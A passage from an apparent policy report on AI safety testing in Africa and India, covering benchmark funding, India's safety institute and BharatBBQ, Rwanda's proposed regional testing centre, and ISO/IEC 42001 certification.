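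No developer or regulator is publicly known to have used the benchmark since its release on 29 July 2026. As tech.africa points out, GSMA published no results for individual models, so a bank or health ministry cannot use it to choose between two chatbots without running the tests itself. Running the 4,216 prompts would cost little, but having people assess the replies would cost more. Akinode and colleagues paid native speakers $0.20 for each reply they assessed. At that rate, three readers for every reply would cost about $2,500 per model. Even a regulator with a small budget could afford this, but someone would have to find the readers and decide what to do about a bad result.

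### Twelve projects and who controlled them

Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, a period that ended before the contest. The projects fall into three of the four arrangements in their framework.

Four were extractive collaborations, largely controlled by outsiders. Two of these were the joint tests in which Kenya took part. In the third, researchers at the University of Barcelona tested a model for reading fetal ultrasound scans on data from 120 patients in five African countries. Ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting images, but the design and analysis took place in Spain. The study ran on a single ordinary graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware cannot explain why the African hospitals did not have a larger role. In the fourth, Georgia Tech and Google Research tested medical models for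 cultural bias, using published material on herbal remedies from ten African countries. No author was affiliated with an African institution.

Five were cases of dependent innovation, in which African researchers designed the projects but lacked their own infrastructure. Three were benchmarks from Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. One, Uhura, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic on science questions and truthfulness in six African languages. OpenAI provided free credits, and several co-authors worked there. The other two projects ran no models. In one, Kenyan researchers criticised OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench for neglecting tropical diseases, among other flaws. In the other, a team led from Rwanda reviewed research on AI in African universities.

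The remaining three, Sunbird AI, Lelapa AI and SAfriSenti, had constrained independence and controlled at least part of their infrastructure. The table compares them with IrokoBench, a Masakhane benchmark that relied on more outside sources than any other project.

| Project | Work | Resources | Main obstacle to continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI, Uganda | Tested speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu | Hewlett Foundation grant, which paid for about 20 hours on high-end GPUs | The grant must be renewed |
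| Lelapa AI, South Africa | Built the small language model InkubaLM and tested it on six tasks | Free Microsoft Azure credits for eight high-end GPUs, plus venture funding | Microsoft can withdraw the credits |
| SAfriSenti, South African universities | Collected over 115,000 tweets in five languages and tested how well models recognise sentiment | University computers and paid cloud services, with no dedicated funding | Volunteers must label the data |
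| IrokoBench, Masakhane | Translated three sets of tasks into 17 languages and tested models on them | Lacuna Fund, Oracle, OpenAI, Google and Cohere For AI | The team must apply again for each short-term source |

Adan and colleagues rate Sunbird and SAfriSenti as highly independent and the other two as partly independent. But Sunbird's and SAfriSenti's work was cheap to run (at the $2 an hour assumed earlier for HELM, 20 GPU-hours would cost $40), and neither project tested a chatbot's safeguards. Adan and colleagues class only Uhura and the two joint exercises as multilingual safety testing, so none of the twelve shows that an African team can independently test the safety of a leading commercial model. A larger grant would pay for more queries to such a model, but its developer would still decide who may use it and for how long.

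### What credits and grants allow

Company credits cover either one project or a fixed amount of use. Amazon's credits last 12 months, and OpenAI does not disclose how long its credits last. Adan and colleagues checked the programmes that African projects used and found none that offered long-term access with automatic renewal. Researchers had to apply again, usually in competition with others or at the company's discretion.

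Credits for a closed model normally let a team see only the model's replies, and only after release, so the team cannot examine its internal workings or influence the decision to release it. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access. None of the commercial programmes publishes its rules on what researchers may publish.

Foundation grants have different limits. The Lacuna Fund requires open data and public results, which suits benchmark builders. But its grants are for datasets, so a team may have to find computing power and model access elsewhere. Hewlett's grants can last several years and generally leave academics free to publish. A team that uses its own computers has the most freedom, but it can then test only models that it can download and run.

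These limits affected two of the newest benchmarks. To save money, Azime and colleagues tried five versions of their instructions on free models but only one on paid models. They also tested refusals on only some of the models, because AI judging and human checks were expensive. The developer of Grok 3 and Grok 4 withdrew both models partway through Akinode and colleagues' study, leaving some results incomplete. A well-funded evaluator would have had the same problem unless it had arranged lasting access.

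There is much less evidence that funders suppress bad results than that tests are difficult to repeat. Akinode and colleagues had credits from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and three of them worked at Microsoft, but they reported that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful answers to 32.6 percent of harmful prompts in African languages, compared with 13.9 percent in English. Azime and colleagues received model access from Cohere and had a co-author there, but gave Cohere's Tiny Aya a safety score of 49 in African languages and 80 in English. These examples don't rule out pressure, since a study researchers dropped to keep a company's goodwill would leave no public trace.

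### How data protection law adds to the cost

Data laws also make some tests more expensive. According to Dias, the Artificial Intelligence Center of Excellence (AICE) Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, had to use federated learning and blockchain cryptography to assess AI safety while complying with Kenya's Data Protection Act and other countries' rules against moving data abroad. Federated learning trains a model on data without moving them off the devices that hold them. Both techniques are expensive and hard to implement.

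Dias argues that removing names and other identifying details could protect people equally well for a fraction of the cost. That may be true of some data, but people can sometimes be identified from supposedly anonymous medical records. The law probably matters little for prompts like those in the GSMA contest, which contain no real person's records. It is a bigger obstacle to testing a hospital's diagnostic tool or a bank's credit-scoring system on real cases. Orembo thinks international safety work neglects these uses of AI, so the law could make some of the most useful local tests the hardest to run.

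### Aid money and a new Global South network

AI for Development (AI4D) has much more money than any of the benchmark grants described so far. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC) and Sweden's aid agency started it in Africa in 2020 as a five-year programme worth 20 million Canadian dollars. IDRC says the programme funded three policy research hubs, three university laboratories and nearly 100 local projects. At the Bletchley Park AI summit in 2023, IDRC and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) announced a new phase worth £38 million, according to AI4D.

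The partners later extended the programme across the Indo-Pacific, for which Britain added 34.7 million Canadian dollars and IDRC 6.9 million. The current phase runs until March 2029. FCDO's first annual review, *AI for Development* (2025), puts its value at £63.6 million, of which FCDO pays £53 million. FCDO gave the programme's results an A+ in that review.

Testing is only one possible use of this money, since AI4D also supports work on African languages, regulation, health and education. Its projects include an app to make public transport safer for women in the Philippines. The most relevant grantee is the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security at the University of Cape Town, announced in 2025. IDRC describes it as the twelfth AI4D laboratory in sub-Saharan Africa and the first to focus on policy and governance. Its stated task is to get African priorities into global safety debates,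 which does not necessarily involve running tests. AI4D could easily pay for repeat testing as well. At the rates Akinode and colleagues paid, having people mark the GSMA benchmark for ten models would cost about $25,000 a year, plus model fees and an organiser's salary.

The Global South AI Safety Research Network, also called the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, launched at the AI summit in India in February 2026. Its founders are research and civil-society organisations from India, Brazil and Africa, including Digital Futures Lab and a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. According to Digital Watch, it planned five projects for its first year:

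- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidelines for public procurement
- evaluation methods, with a focus on effects on jobs
- tests of health information systems

The procurement guidelines could matter most, because they might give ministries a reason to use test results. The network's budget and funders are unclear. It launched as many similar efforts were starting, and Balaraman Ravindran of the Madras centre asked the new networks to coordinate instead of competing.

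Aid cuts threaten this work, but it is hard to tell how much damage they have done so far. AI4D has listed the American aid agency USAID and its Swedish counterpart as additional funders. The US government closed USAID in 2025, and it is unclear how much USAID had contributed or whether anyone replaced the money. Britain pays most of AI4D's budget and announced deep cuts to its overall aid spending in February 2025, although AI4D was growing at the time. The new network is also at risk because one of its founders, the Global Center on AI Governance, co-leads the Cape Town hub that Britain and Canada fund.

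### What the funders gain, and whether the money helps

GSMA represents mobile operators, which want people to use AI on their phones. In the contest announcement, GSMA's director of AI initiatives, Louis Powell, who also co-authored AfriGuard, presented safety as necessary for digital growth (GSMA, 2026). GSMA's members would benefit from safer chatbots in Swahili or Hausa, but they might be less keen to fund a test of the AI they themselves use to handle complaints or approve loans.

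Cloud companies can use credits to attract researchers to their platforms, and model developers learn about failures before customers do. Credits also cost a company less than their face value. Foundations usually want data that others can reuse, but their money isn't always separate from company or aid money. For example, Google's charitable arm and IDRC support the Lacuna Fund, which helped pay for IrokoBench and AfriGuard.

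Aid ministries have diplomatic aims too. Britain announced its part in AI4D at a summit it was hosting, and later extended the programme to a region where it wants more influence. These interests affect which tests get funded, though they don't make the resulting tests wrong. A harm that would embarrass every likely funder may go untested.

The dependence that Adan and colleagues describe is a good reason to ask for longer grants and guaranteed access, but not to refuse the money on offer. Without that money, some of these benchmarks would probably not exist. The next team can reuse their prompts after the credits run out, instead of recruiting translators again.

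Some projects also produce tools that are cheap to run. Azime and colleagues used their data to train small safety filters for African languages, which performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. A start-up in Lagos or Addis Ababa could run one without donated credits.

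## India's AI safety institute and Rwanda's offer of a regional testing centre

Grants and company credits run out, so a government that wants to keep testing AI may prefer to fund a permanent testing body, either its own or one shared with its neighbours. India announced a national AI safety institute in January 2025, and in September 2026 Rwanda offered to host shared testing for countries across Africa.

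### A hub and its spokes

India's institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), it would follow a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take on projects. The government then called for partners, with a deadline in June 2025. According to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists funding opportunities, each partner would set up an institute "cell" to do its share of the work.

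Britain employs its testers in a single institute. India's design suits a country with 22 official languages, because a university in Chennai could test models in Tamil and one in Kolkata could test them in Bengali. But the hub's staff still have to choose the tests, keep the cells' methods consistent and negotiate with AI developers.

The projects started before the institute did. In December 2024 the government told the upper house of parliament that it had selected projects on themes such as algorithm auditing, bias mitigation and machine unlearning, which means removing the effect of some training data from a model (Rajya Sabha, 2024). In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported eight projects on responsible AI. The mission picked five more from over 400 proposals, including work on detecting deepfakes and auditing bias, according to AI Spectrum India's *India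 selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI*. These two groups are probably the 13 projects that the mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, mentioned in October 2026. Many of them develop methods and tools, which is useful but different from testing the models Indians already use.

Little of the money for India's AI mission goes to safety. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) puts the total budget at about 104 billion rupees, with 44 percent for computing and 19 percent for developing Indian AI models. India initially set aside $2 million for trust and safety, which is well under 1 percent of the total.

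However, chips are not the main shortage. By June 2026 the mission's shared computing facility had more than 45,000 GPUs, and Dias's minimum for testing a large model is four to eight, so a testing team could do a great deal with a tiny share of them.

### Does India have a working tester?

Official accounts differ on whether the institute has been established. In its call for partners, IndiaAI says that the government has established it and made it responsible for the safe development and use of AI in India. *As AI agents grow more autonomous, India faces a safety-regulation test* (Shinde, 2026) also describes it as established. But Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that Shrivastava said in October that the mission would add projects after the institute's "formal constitution". A month later, officials told NDTV that the government was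 still considering an AI safety institute (*AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*).

Rudra Chaudhuri, of the Global Innovation Square, an initiative linked to the Indian think tank ORF, argues in the Hindustan Times that no Indian body, public or private, is dedicated solely to independently testing the models released to Indian users. He says the IT ministry advertised for a director only in May 2026, more than a year after the institute was announced. He also thinks that India will have little influence on international standards without its own test results, and that the armed forces should not have to rely on a vendor's assurances about a system that might inform decisions to use force.

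Both accounts can be true if the institute is, for now, a set of research projects without a permanent testing team. The evidence favours the critics on the narrower question of whether India has a national body that regularly tests models. The government has set up two other bodies since publishing its AI governance guidelines in November 2025, but Mint's *AI governance* (2026) describes their jobs as coordinating ministries and giving technical and policy advice.

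Researchers at IIT Bombay published a large bias benchmark in August 2025. Another critic, IIT Jodhpur professor Mayank Vatsa, still told the October conference that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark, which is true only if bias doesn't count as a safety problem.

### Rebuilding BBQ for India

The researchers started from BBQ, the American benchmark that leaves out caste. Each BBQ item has a short story about people from two groups, a question, and three possible answers: the stereotyped group, the other group and "unknown". In the ambiguous version, the story doesn't contain the answer, so "unknown" is correct. The other version adds a sentence that gives the answer, to test whether the model gives that answer even when it contradicts the stereotype.

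Tomar, Sahoo and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *BharatBBQ*, describe how they rebuilt the test.

1. They collected stereotypes. An online form brought in 241 responses from all over India, and the team kept ideas that at least three people had mentioned. It added others from earlier research and dropped any that it could not support with a reliable article. This left 307 stereotypes in 13 categories.
2. They sorted BBQ's question templates. They left out race and removed 16 templates from other categories, including one about Jewish people and greed, a stereotype with little presence in India. They adapted 20 and kept 164 unchanged. In a question about a bombing, for example, they took out Iranians, Iraqis and several other nationalities and added Pakistanis.
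3. They wrote 139 new templates, including 25 on caste and 41 on region. Two reviewers who knew Indian society checked each one.
4. They filled the templates with names of groups or people. Indian surnames often indicate caste, so a question about a Mr Agarwal can reveal caste bias without mentioning caste. This produced 49,108 examples in English.
5. They machine-translated the examples into Hindi, Marathi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Odia and Assamese, then back into English. Software compared the result with the original. If the similarity score was below 0.75, a human annotator checked and corrected the translation. The eight versions together contain 392,864 examples.
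6. They added a new way of scoring bias.

The new score fixes a flaw in an existing one. Each story comes with a negative question, which invites the stereotype, and a non-negative one, which asks the opposite. For ambiguous stories, the existing score is the number of times a model names the stereotyped group minus the number of times it names the other group, divided by the number of questions. Suppose a model names the stereotyped group for all 50 negative questions and the other group for all 50 non-negative ones. The existing score is (50 − 50) / 100 = 0, so the model looks unbiased although it followed the stereotype every time. The new score adds the two kinds of stereotyped answer, which gives (50 + 50) / 100 = 1, the maximum.

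The Indian test, BharatBBQ, detected bias that the American one, BBQ, missed. Tomar and colleagues compared the English versions of the two tests on five small open models. Llama's bias score on disability was 0.11 on BBQ and 0.33 on BharatBBQ. A model from the Indian company Sarvam showed almost no bias on BBQ's ambiguous questions but did on BharatBBQ's, possibly because its training data included BBQ. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to current chatbots, but testers could put the same questions to newer models.

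Language is the weakest part of the adaptation. All eight versions contain the same examples, translated from English, so the Tamil version doesn't test stereotypes that exist only in Tamil. Mustafa and Wu's criticism of translated safety tests applies here, although the English originals are Indian.

### After the AI Impact Summit

At the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments, including one to strengthen evaluation across languages and cultures. Because the commitments are voluntary, each company can choose which languages to test and what to publish, so India still needs its own tester. At the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition whose working groups Chaudhuri lists among the places where AI standards are emerging.

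India's IT ministry published its own test suite in July. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), whose code and data are public, runs on Inspect, the free British software. It has six parts: general knowledge in 16 languages, social bias, harmful requests in Indian languages, jailbreaks over several turns, cultural knowledge, and the misuse of India's digital public services.

The part on public services has no close foreign equivalent. It covers Aadhaar, the biometric identity system with 1.39 billion people enrolled, and UPI, the national payments system. A model fails if it helps someone fake an Aadhaar check or write a phishing message about UPI. It also fails if it refuses to explain how to enrol for Aadhaar, since people are entitled to that information.

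So far the ministry has reported only a pilot, which tested five open models with five questions per model in most parts. All five models refused every harmful request in Indian languages, but each received only five such requests. The only statistically significant gap was on public services, where the best two models passed all five questions and DeepSeek-R1 14B passed one. Even that gap is uncertain because the ministry did not correct for multiple comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five models tested, also served as the automated judge. The ministry recommends using at least 50 questions per task before drawing firm conclusions.

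The suite's bias test has the same name, BharatBBQ, as the IIT Bombay benchmark and covers similar categories, but the ministry's paper doesn't cite Tomar and colleagues or mention the safety institute. A working hub could have combined the two efforts, or at least explained how they differ.

### What India cannot test

Indian testers can examine open models cheaply, since each run of the ministry's suite used a single GPU. This does not extend to the most advanced closed models. In July 2026 CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, opened an "AI war room" to look for vulnerabilities using models with 60 to 70 percent of the capability of the leading ones. The IT ministry's top civil servant called it a dry run, according to *Cert-In operationalises AI war room to work on frontier AI models* (Aryan, 2026).

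CERT-In and a few other Indian agencies briefly had access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model, but lost it when the US government limited foreigners' access. In mid-July India was negotiating with Washington and the companies to get it back.

India also has no law that requires developers to submit their models for testing. In November CERT-In published guidelines for auditing AI systems, and the guidelines sort these systems into four levels of criticality. Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* reports that they bind only the auditors on CERT-In's approved list. These auditors will apply them to large companies that need a security audit, so the guidelines may have more effect than their legal status suggests.

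A consultation paper on broader AI regulation is late. The IT minister promised it by early November, but in December officials were still revising it to keep up with new developments and gave no date, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*. They expect to leave detailed rules to each sector's regulators. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, who works for an AI testing company, told Shinde that India needs an independent regulator empowered to demand tests and delay releases. His company might gain business from such a rule, but he is right that an institute without legal powers depends on developers' goodwill.

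### Rwanda's offer

Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, made his offer at a discussion of AI governance during the UN General Assembly. According to KT Press, he argued that countries which don't build advanced models should not simply trust that models built elsewhere will work for their own populations. Most states cannot assess advanced models today and won't be able to for years, so giving them a seat in international talks changes little, or as he put it, "inclusion without capacity is ceremonial". He said Rwanda's new National AI Agency was ready to host shared testing and help other African countries learn to evaluate models themselves.

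The argument is sound but incomplete, and Kenya's experience in the joint tests supports it. Most countries don't run their own crash tests for cars, and a government can likewise use AI test results from others, as long as the tests cover its languages and it can question the methods.

Rwanda's National AI Agency, which the cabinet approved on 8 June 2026, is too new to test anything for its neighbours. Ethics and safety is one of seven areas in its mandate, and the technology minister called the agency Rwanda's "central engine for AI implementation" in The New Times' *Inside the newly approved National AI Agency*. In late October the president appointed its heads of operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships, according to allAfrica's *National Ai Agency Gets New Leaders*. None of these posts is specifically for safety or testing. Because the agency exists to spread AI, it may also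 be slow to publish results that discourage people from using the technology.

KT Press's report on the offer mentions no budget, partners or agreement with an AI company. At another event in New York that month, Nsengiyumva named affordable computing and energy as Rwanda's biggest constraints. iAfrica's *'A Market, Not a Participant'* (2026) notes that he gave no budget or timeline for the agency.

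*Rwanda Launches Dedicated AI Agency to Drive Investment and Innovation* (Njoya, 2026) reports that the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub has secured about $17 million. That is more than eight times India's initial allocation for trust and safety, but the hub's purpose is to spread the use of AI. The hub's director is now head of operations at Rwanda's new AI agency. Rwanda has also worked with foreign partners on its national AI policy, which Germany's GIZ and a centre in Rwanda affiliated with the World Economic Forum helped shape. A donor or the proposed UN fund for AI might pay for a testing centre.

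Money would not quickly solve the shortage of people. Carl Mabuka writes in allAfrica's *From Policy to People* (2026) that he once looked for someone in Kigali to adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda. He could think of two people, and both were fully booked for the year. His evidence is anecdotal, but a regional centre would need several such people for Kinyarwanda alone.

Rwanda also has competition. On 27 October, Eswatini's standards authority and AICE Africa launched an AI safety and standards centre, according to The Standard's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. The centre, based in southern Africa, will train auditors and regulators, and it plans to open a testing laboratory with shared assessment methods. With Kenya's institute and the Cape Town hub, at least four African bodies now want a role in AI safety for the continent. Some variety is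 useful, but one good laboratory would be better than four half-staffed ones.

### A national institute or a shared centre?

Governments that shared a testing centre would save more on engineers than on computing, because they would not each have to build and maintain the same testing system. If ten governments had split the $38,001 in model fees for the HELM benchmark, each would have saved about $34,000, which is less than many engineers' annual salary.

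Language work is harder to share. At the rate Akinode and colleagues paid, three native speakers could mark 1,000 replies for $600 per model, but a centre would have to pay that again for each language and find the speakers, most of whom live in other countries. A shared centre would therefore work best with a small group of engineers in one place and paid teams of native speakers elsewhere, much like India's hub-and-spoke model.

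Staffing is the best argument for a regional centre in Africa. Where specialists are scarce, ten of them could run serious tests as one team but could do very little if spread across ten institutes. However, the centre could hire away the only person in a neighbouring country's health ministry who understood its reports. India has a much larger technical workforce and doesn't need to pool staff with other countries, but it hasn't yet put enough specialists in one organisation with a clear job.

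A national institute can have stronger legal powers than a regional centre. India's parliament could require developers to submit models to the institute, or bar ministries from buying untested ones. A centre in Kigali would have no authority in Kenya or Tanzania unless those countries granted it. Even in Rwanda, the agency's power to compel companies is unclear, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance*. Politics would also be an obstacle. The Democratic Republic of Congo accuses Rwanda of backing rebels on its territory and would be very unlikely to let a Rwandan government agency test its hospitals' systems. Neighbours might more easily accept a centre run by the African Union or a board of member states, even if it were in Kigali.

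Access to a model before its release depends on bargaining power, and India should have plenty. It is one of ChatGPT's largest markets, and NatStrat's *India's AI Gambit* argues that its customers, talent and data entitle it to demand responsible behaviour from AI companies. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of a Paris-based group that promotes AI safety, suggested that India could become a testing ground for advanced models, as it did for generic drugs (Business Standard's *AI safety frameworks must keep pace with rapid advances in LLM tools*). But India's importance to Anthropic as a market did not prevent the loss of Claude Mythos, because the US government cut off access.

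Rwanda has only 14 million people and little bargaining power on its own. A group of African countries would have more if they agreed to buy only systems that the shared centre had tested. Companies could also gain. Nsengiyumva argued in New York that an application licensed in Rwanda should not have to win approval again in 54 jurisdictions. If several governments accepted one test report, developers would have a commercial reason to give the centre early access. Rwanda could start negotiating such an agreement now, before it has a laboratory.

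## ISO/IEC 42001 and the international standards bodies

Rwanda wants many countries to accept a single assessment of an AI product. A similar arrangement already exists for AI companies, but it assesses their management rather than their models. It is based on ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard on how an organisation should manage the AI it develops, sells or uses. ISO, a federation of national standards bodies, and the IEC, which specialises in electrical and electronic technology, published the standard in December 2023. India adopted the text in July 2024, and Indian public records show most of the steps between the committee that wrote the standard and the companies that now hold certificates.

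### What a certificate covers

A lender in Mumbai that uses AI to decide who gets a loan would have to take these steps to be certified under the Indian edition of the standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

1. Decide which of its activities the management system covers, write an AI policy and make particular people responsible for it.
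2. Assess the system's risks and its possible effects on individuals and society, taking into account where the lender uses it.
3. Choose controls to reduce the risks. The standard lists 38, such as keeping event logs and recording where data came from. The lender may leave some out if it explains why.
4. Get managers to approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.
5. Monitor the results, carry out internal audits at planned intervals and correct any failures.

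One of the 38 controls requires the organisation to define and document how it will test the system, and to specify criteria for using those tests. The standard doesn't prescribe which tests to run, in which languages, or what score is good enough. If the lender found that its system rejected applicants with certain surnames more often, its managers could record the remaining risk as acceptable and still conform to the standard, as long as they broke no law.

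A certificate therefore shows that an organisation has a process for finding and handling risks, not that any particular model is safe. Dias classes ISO/IEC 42001 as a procedural evaluation and recommends combining such evaluations, as far as possible, with tests of the AI itself. A good auditor can still ask, for example, why an Indian lender's impact assessment never mentions caste, but has no set threshold for judging the answer.

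Buyers also need to check which part of a company a certificate covers. The certification company DQS awarded one to a single unit of HCLTech, a large Indian IT company. HCLTech also has a certificate for its enterprise-wide system.

### Voting and drafting in SC 42

The committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42) writes ISO and IEC's general AI standards. In October 2019 it set up an advisory group on a management standard. It approved the project plan a year later, and publication took another three years.

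Experts nominated by national standards bodies write a draft in a working group, the committee's members comment on it, and the group revises it. National bodies then vote. Each country has one vote, according to *Overview of the AI Standards Program and Novel Ecosystem Approach* (Diab, 2024). The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, not counting abstentions. Participating members must vote, while observers can follow the work and comment. Wael William Diab, an American, chairs the committee.

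Membership of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 has grown quickly. In December 2020, ISO counted 31 participating members and 16 observers. The *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (2024) gives 25 observers and, on different pages, either 40 or 45 participating members. More than a third of the national bodies, or at least 22, come from developing countries, but the plan doesn't give the number of these that are participating members.

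If developing countries held more than a third of the participating seats and all voted together, they could block any draft. That is unlikely, because their interests differ and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 settles most questions before a formal vote. Its *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions, all unanimous unless otherwise noted.

Writing the drafts gives a country more influence than voting on them, and developing countries are much weaker in drafting. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the parent committee for information technology, lists 17 posts for people who chair or administer SC 42 and its working groups. Rich countries held 15, China held one, and a South African held the other as co-leader of a group on language processing. A list from October 2020 names the editors of 11 SC 42 projects. One was Indian, one was Chinese, and the rest came from Britain, France,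 Germany and Japan.

### What it costs to take part

The committee holds two plenary meetings a year, each about a week long, in cities such as Berlin, Vienna and Seoul. If a trip costs $3,000, sending two people to both meetings costs $12,000 a year, on top of the fees that national bodies pay to belong to ISO and the IEC. Even a poor country's standards body might be able to afford that, and about half of the roughly 250 people at a typical plenary attend online.

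Working time is a bigger burden. SC 42 had 44 active projects in September 2024, and most of the drafting takes place between plenaries. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, an Indian group met every week to discuss a single document on checking whether AI systems meet their requirements. That project was scheduled to take 36 months, so an expert who gave it one day a week would spend about 150 working days on it. ISO and the IEC don't pay experts for their time.

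Employers therefore largely decide who can draft. The editor of that document worked for Intel India, and another Indian, from ABB India, led a study of guidance for generative AI. Both represented India but worked for the local arms of foreign companies, one American and one Swiss.

A seat doesn't guarantee a contribution, either. In October 2024 the Bureau of Indian Standards listed the Indian experts registered in SC 42's working groups. Two of them, from Infosys and the state-owned Engineers India, had said they would contribute to particular documents, but the bureau noted "No further response" beside both. China can send far more people. At the parent committee's plenary in Chengdu in November 2025, 29 of the 100 or so delegates were Chinese, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*, though China's delegation was probably larger than usual because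 it was the host.

### How India adopted the standard

India took about seven months to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 had spent four years preparing. The Bureau of Indian Standards' AI committee recommended the text. The committee's active participants include the IT ministry, Infosys, Tata Consultancy Services and two of the Indian Institutes of Technology (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2025). In mid-July 2024 the head of the bureau's electronics department emailed a request for final approval of both this standard and one on snap fasteners in electronic textiles (Garg, 2024).

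The Indian foreword states that the text does not deviate from the original, that "International Standard" should be read as "Indian Standard", and that decimals are written with a comma. India added nothing about caste, Indian languages or public services such as Aadhaar. It has adopted other SC 42 standards in the same way, including one on the quality of AI systems (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2026).

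India backed its adoption of the standard with a way to check the companies that issue certificates. Its National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) had accredited certifiers of other management systems for years. NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria AIMS* (2026) requires certifiers seeking accreditation for AI to meet a general standard for auditors of management systems and a newer one, ISO/IEC 42006, written for audits under 42001. The board reviews the certifier's documents, assesses it on site and then keeps it under surveillance, according to NABCB's *News Updates* (2026).

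To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, the certifier's auditors first read the company's documents to see whether it is ready. They then interview staff and check records to see whether employees follow the company's procedures. If the company corrects any serious failures, it receives a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

Foreign recognition comes from the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC), whose members assess one another and agree to treat one another's accreditation as equivalent. APAC's *Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA) Certificate* (2025) extended India's recognition to AI management systems on 12 August 2025. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, did not grant its first accreditation for 42001 until that November. The table shows what each organisation in this chain examines.

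| Who checks | What they check | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| APAC's members | India's accreditation board | Whether it can judge certifiers |
| India's accreditation board | Certifiers | Whether they are competent and impartial |
| Certifiers | Companies | Whether their processes meet ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Companies | Their own AI systems | Whatever they have decided to test |

Only the company has to test the AI. The other three levels make worthless certificates harder to buy, but they add no independent evidence about how a model behaves. India can now accredit certifiers itself, subject to checks by APAC's other members, but its AI safety institute still has no permanent testing team.

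Kenya shows how much India's accreditation board matters. The Kenya Bureau of Standards sells certification in information security, an older field that has a similar management standard. Business Quest reports that the bureau obtained Dutch accreditation so that its certificates would be recognized worldwide. Kenya's own accreditation body gained international recognition for information security in 2025 (KENAS, 2025), but that recognition did not cover AI management.

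### Trade rules and foreign customers

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base mandatory product rules on international standards where these exist and would be effective. A code attached to the agreement sets the same expectation for standards bodies when they write voluntary standards. A country that wrote its own rules for AI in medical devices might therefore have to explain why it had not used a relevant ISO standard.

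However, these rules put little direct pressure on countries to adopt 42001. The agreement covers goods, but much AI is delivered as a service, and 42001 describes how to run an organisation rather than what a product must do. The agreement also says that developing countries should not be expected to use international standards that don't suit their development, financial and trade needs.

Customers probably matter more. Dias's interviewee said that assurance in developing countries is mostly the work of firms with international clients, and HCLTech, which sells IT services around the world, is one such firm. In a company release reposted by TaxTMI, HCLTech presents its certificate as validation of its AI governance and says that its system aligns with rules such as the EU's AI Act. That is a weaker claim than compliance, since the certificate doesn't replace the conformity assessment that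 the act requires for high-risk systems.

Smaller companies also see certification as a selling point. Quadrasystems (2026), an IT company in Coimbatore, announced that its new certificate placed its AI practice in an elite group worldwide. Certifiers encourage this view. BSI found that 26 percent of the business leaders it surveyed worldwide were taking steps to align with 42001, according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification*. BSI sells certificates as well as being Britain's national standards body, so it gains from making adoption look widespread.

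These announcements show why companies want certificates, but not whether certificates win contracts. The evidence from older standards is a little better. Ishyo Foods, a Rwandan company, obtained a food safety certificate, and the government paid half the cost. The company now supplies several supermarkets and exports to another country in the East African Community, according to The New Times' *Optimism for Rwandan business growth as govt slashes standardisation fees*. The owner says the company grew by over 100 percent in two years and credits quality standards with most of that growth. This is one owner's account, given at an event about standards, and food buyers have had decades to learn what such certificates mean, while few AI buyers have that experience.

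### Help from ISO, the IEC and the ITU

The three main international standards organisations all offer developing countries some help. ISO has a committee on developing-country matters and trains national standards bodies. Countries that are not IEC members can join its free affiliate programme, which lets them follow its work and adopt some of its standards without charge. SC 42 holds free online workshops twice a year, with about 800 registrations each, and in 2024 it was considering a handbook on 42001 for small firms.

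The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states, has the most direct programme for narrowing what it calls the "standardization gap", the difference between rich and developing countries in their ability to obtain, apply, write and influence standards. The programme trains delegates to prepare and defend proposals, and it can pay for some of them to travel to meetings. Most of this concerns the ITU's own standards, which deal mainly with telecommunications, so delegates trained there still need employers willing to give them time for SC 42.

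The ITU also works directly with regulators. From January 2024 to February 2025, its laboratory for the security of digital financial services held 13 clinics with over 853 participants, according to ITU (2025). A regulator that learns to check a mobile payment app for security flaws is better prepared to question an AI vendor, although testing an AI system is different from testing an app's security.

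On 2 December 2025 the three organisations issued the Seoul Statement at a summit on AI standards in South Korea. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) gives the text, which makes four commitments:

- to take social as well as technical questions into account when developing standards
- to deepen understanding of how standards relate to human rights
- to strengthen an inclusive community that develops and applies AI standards
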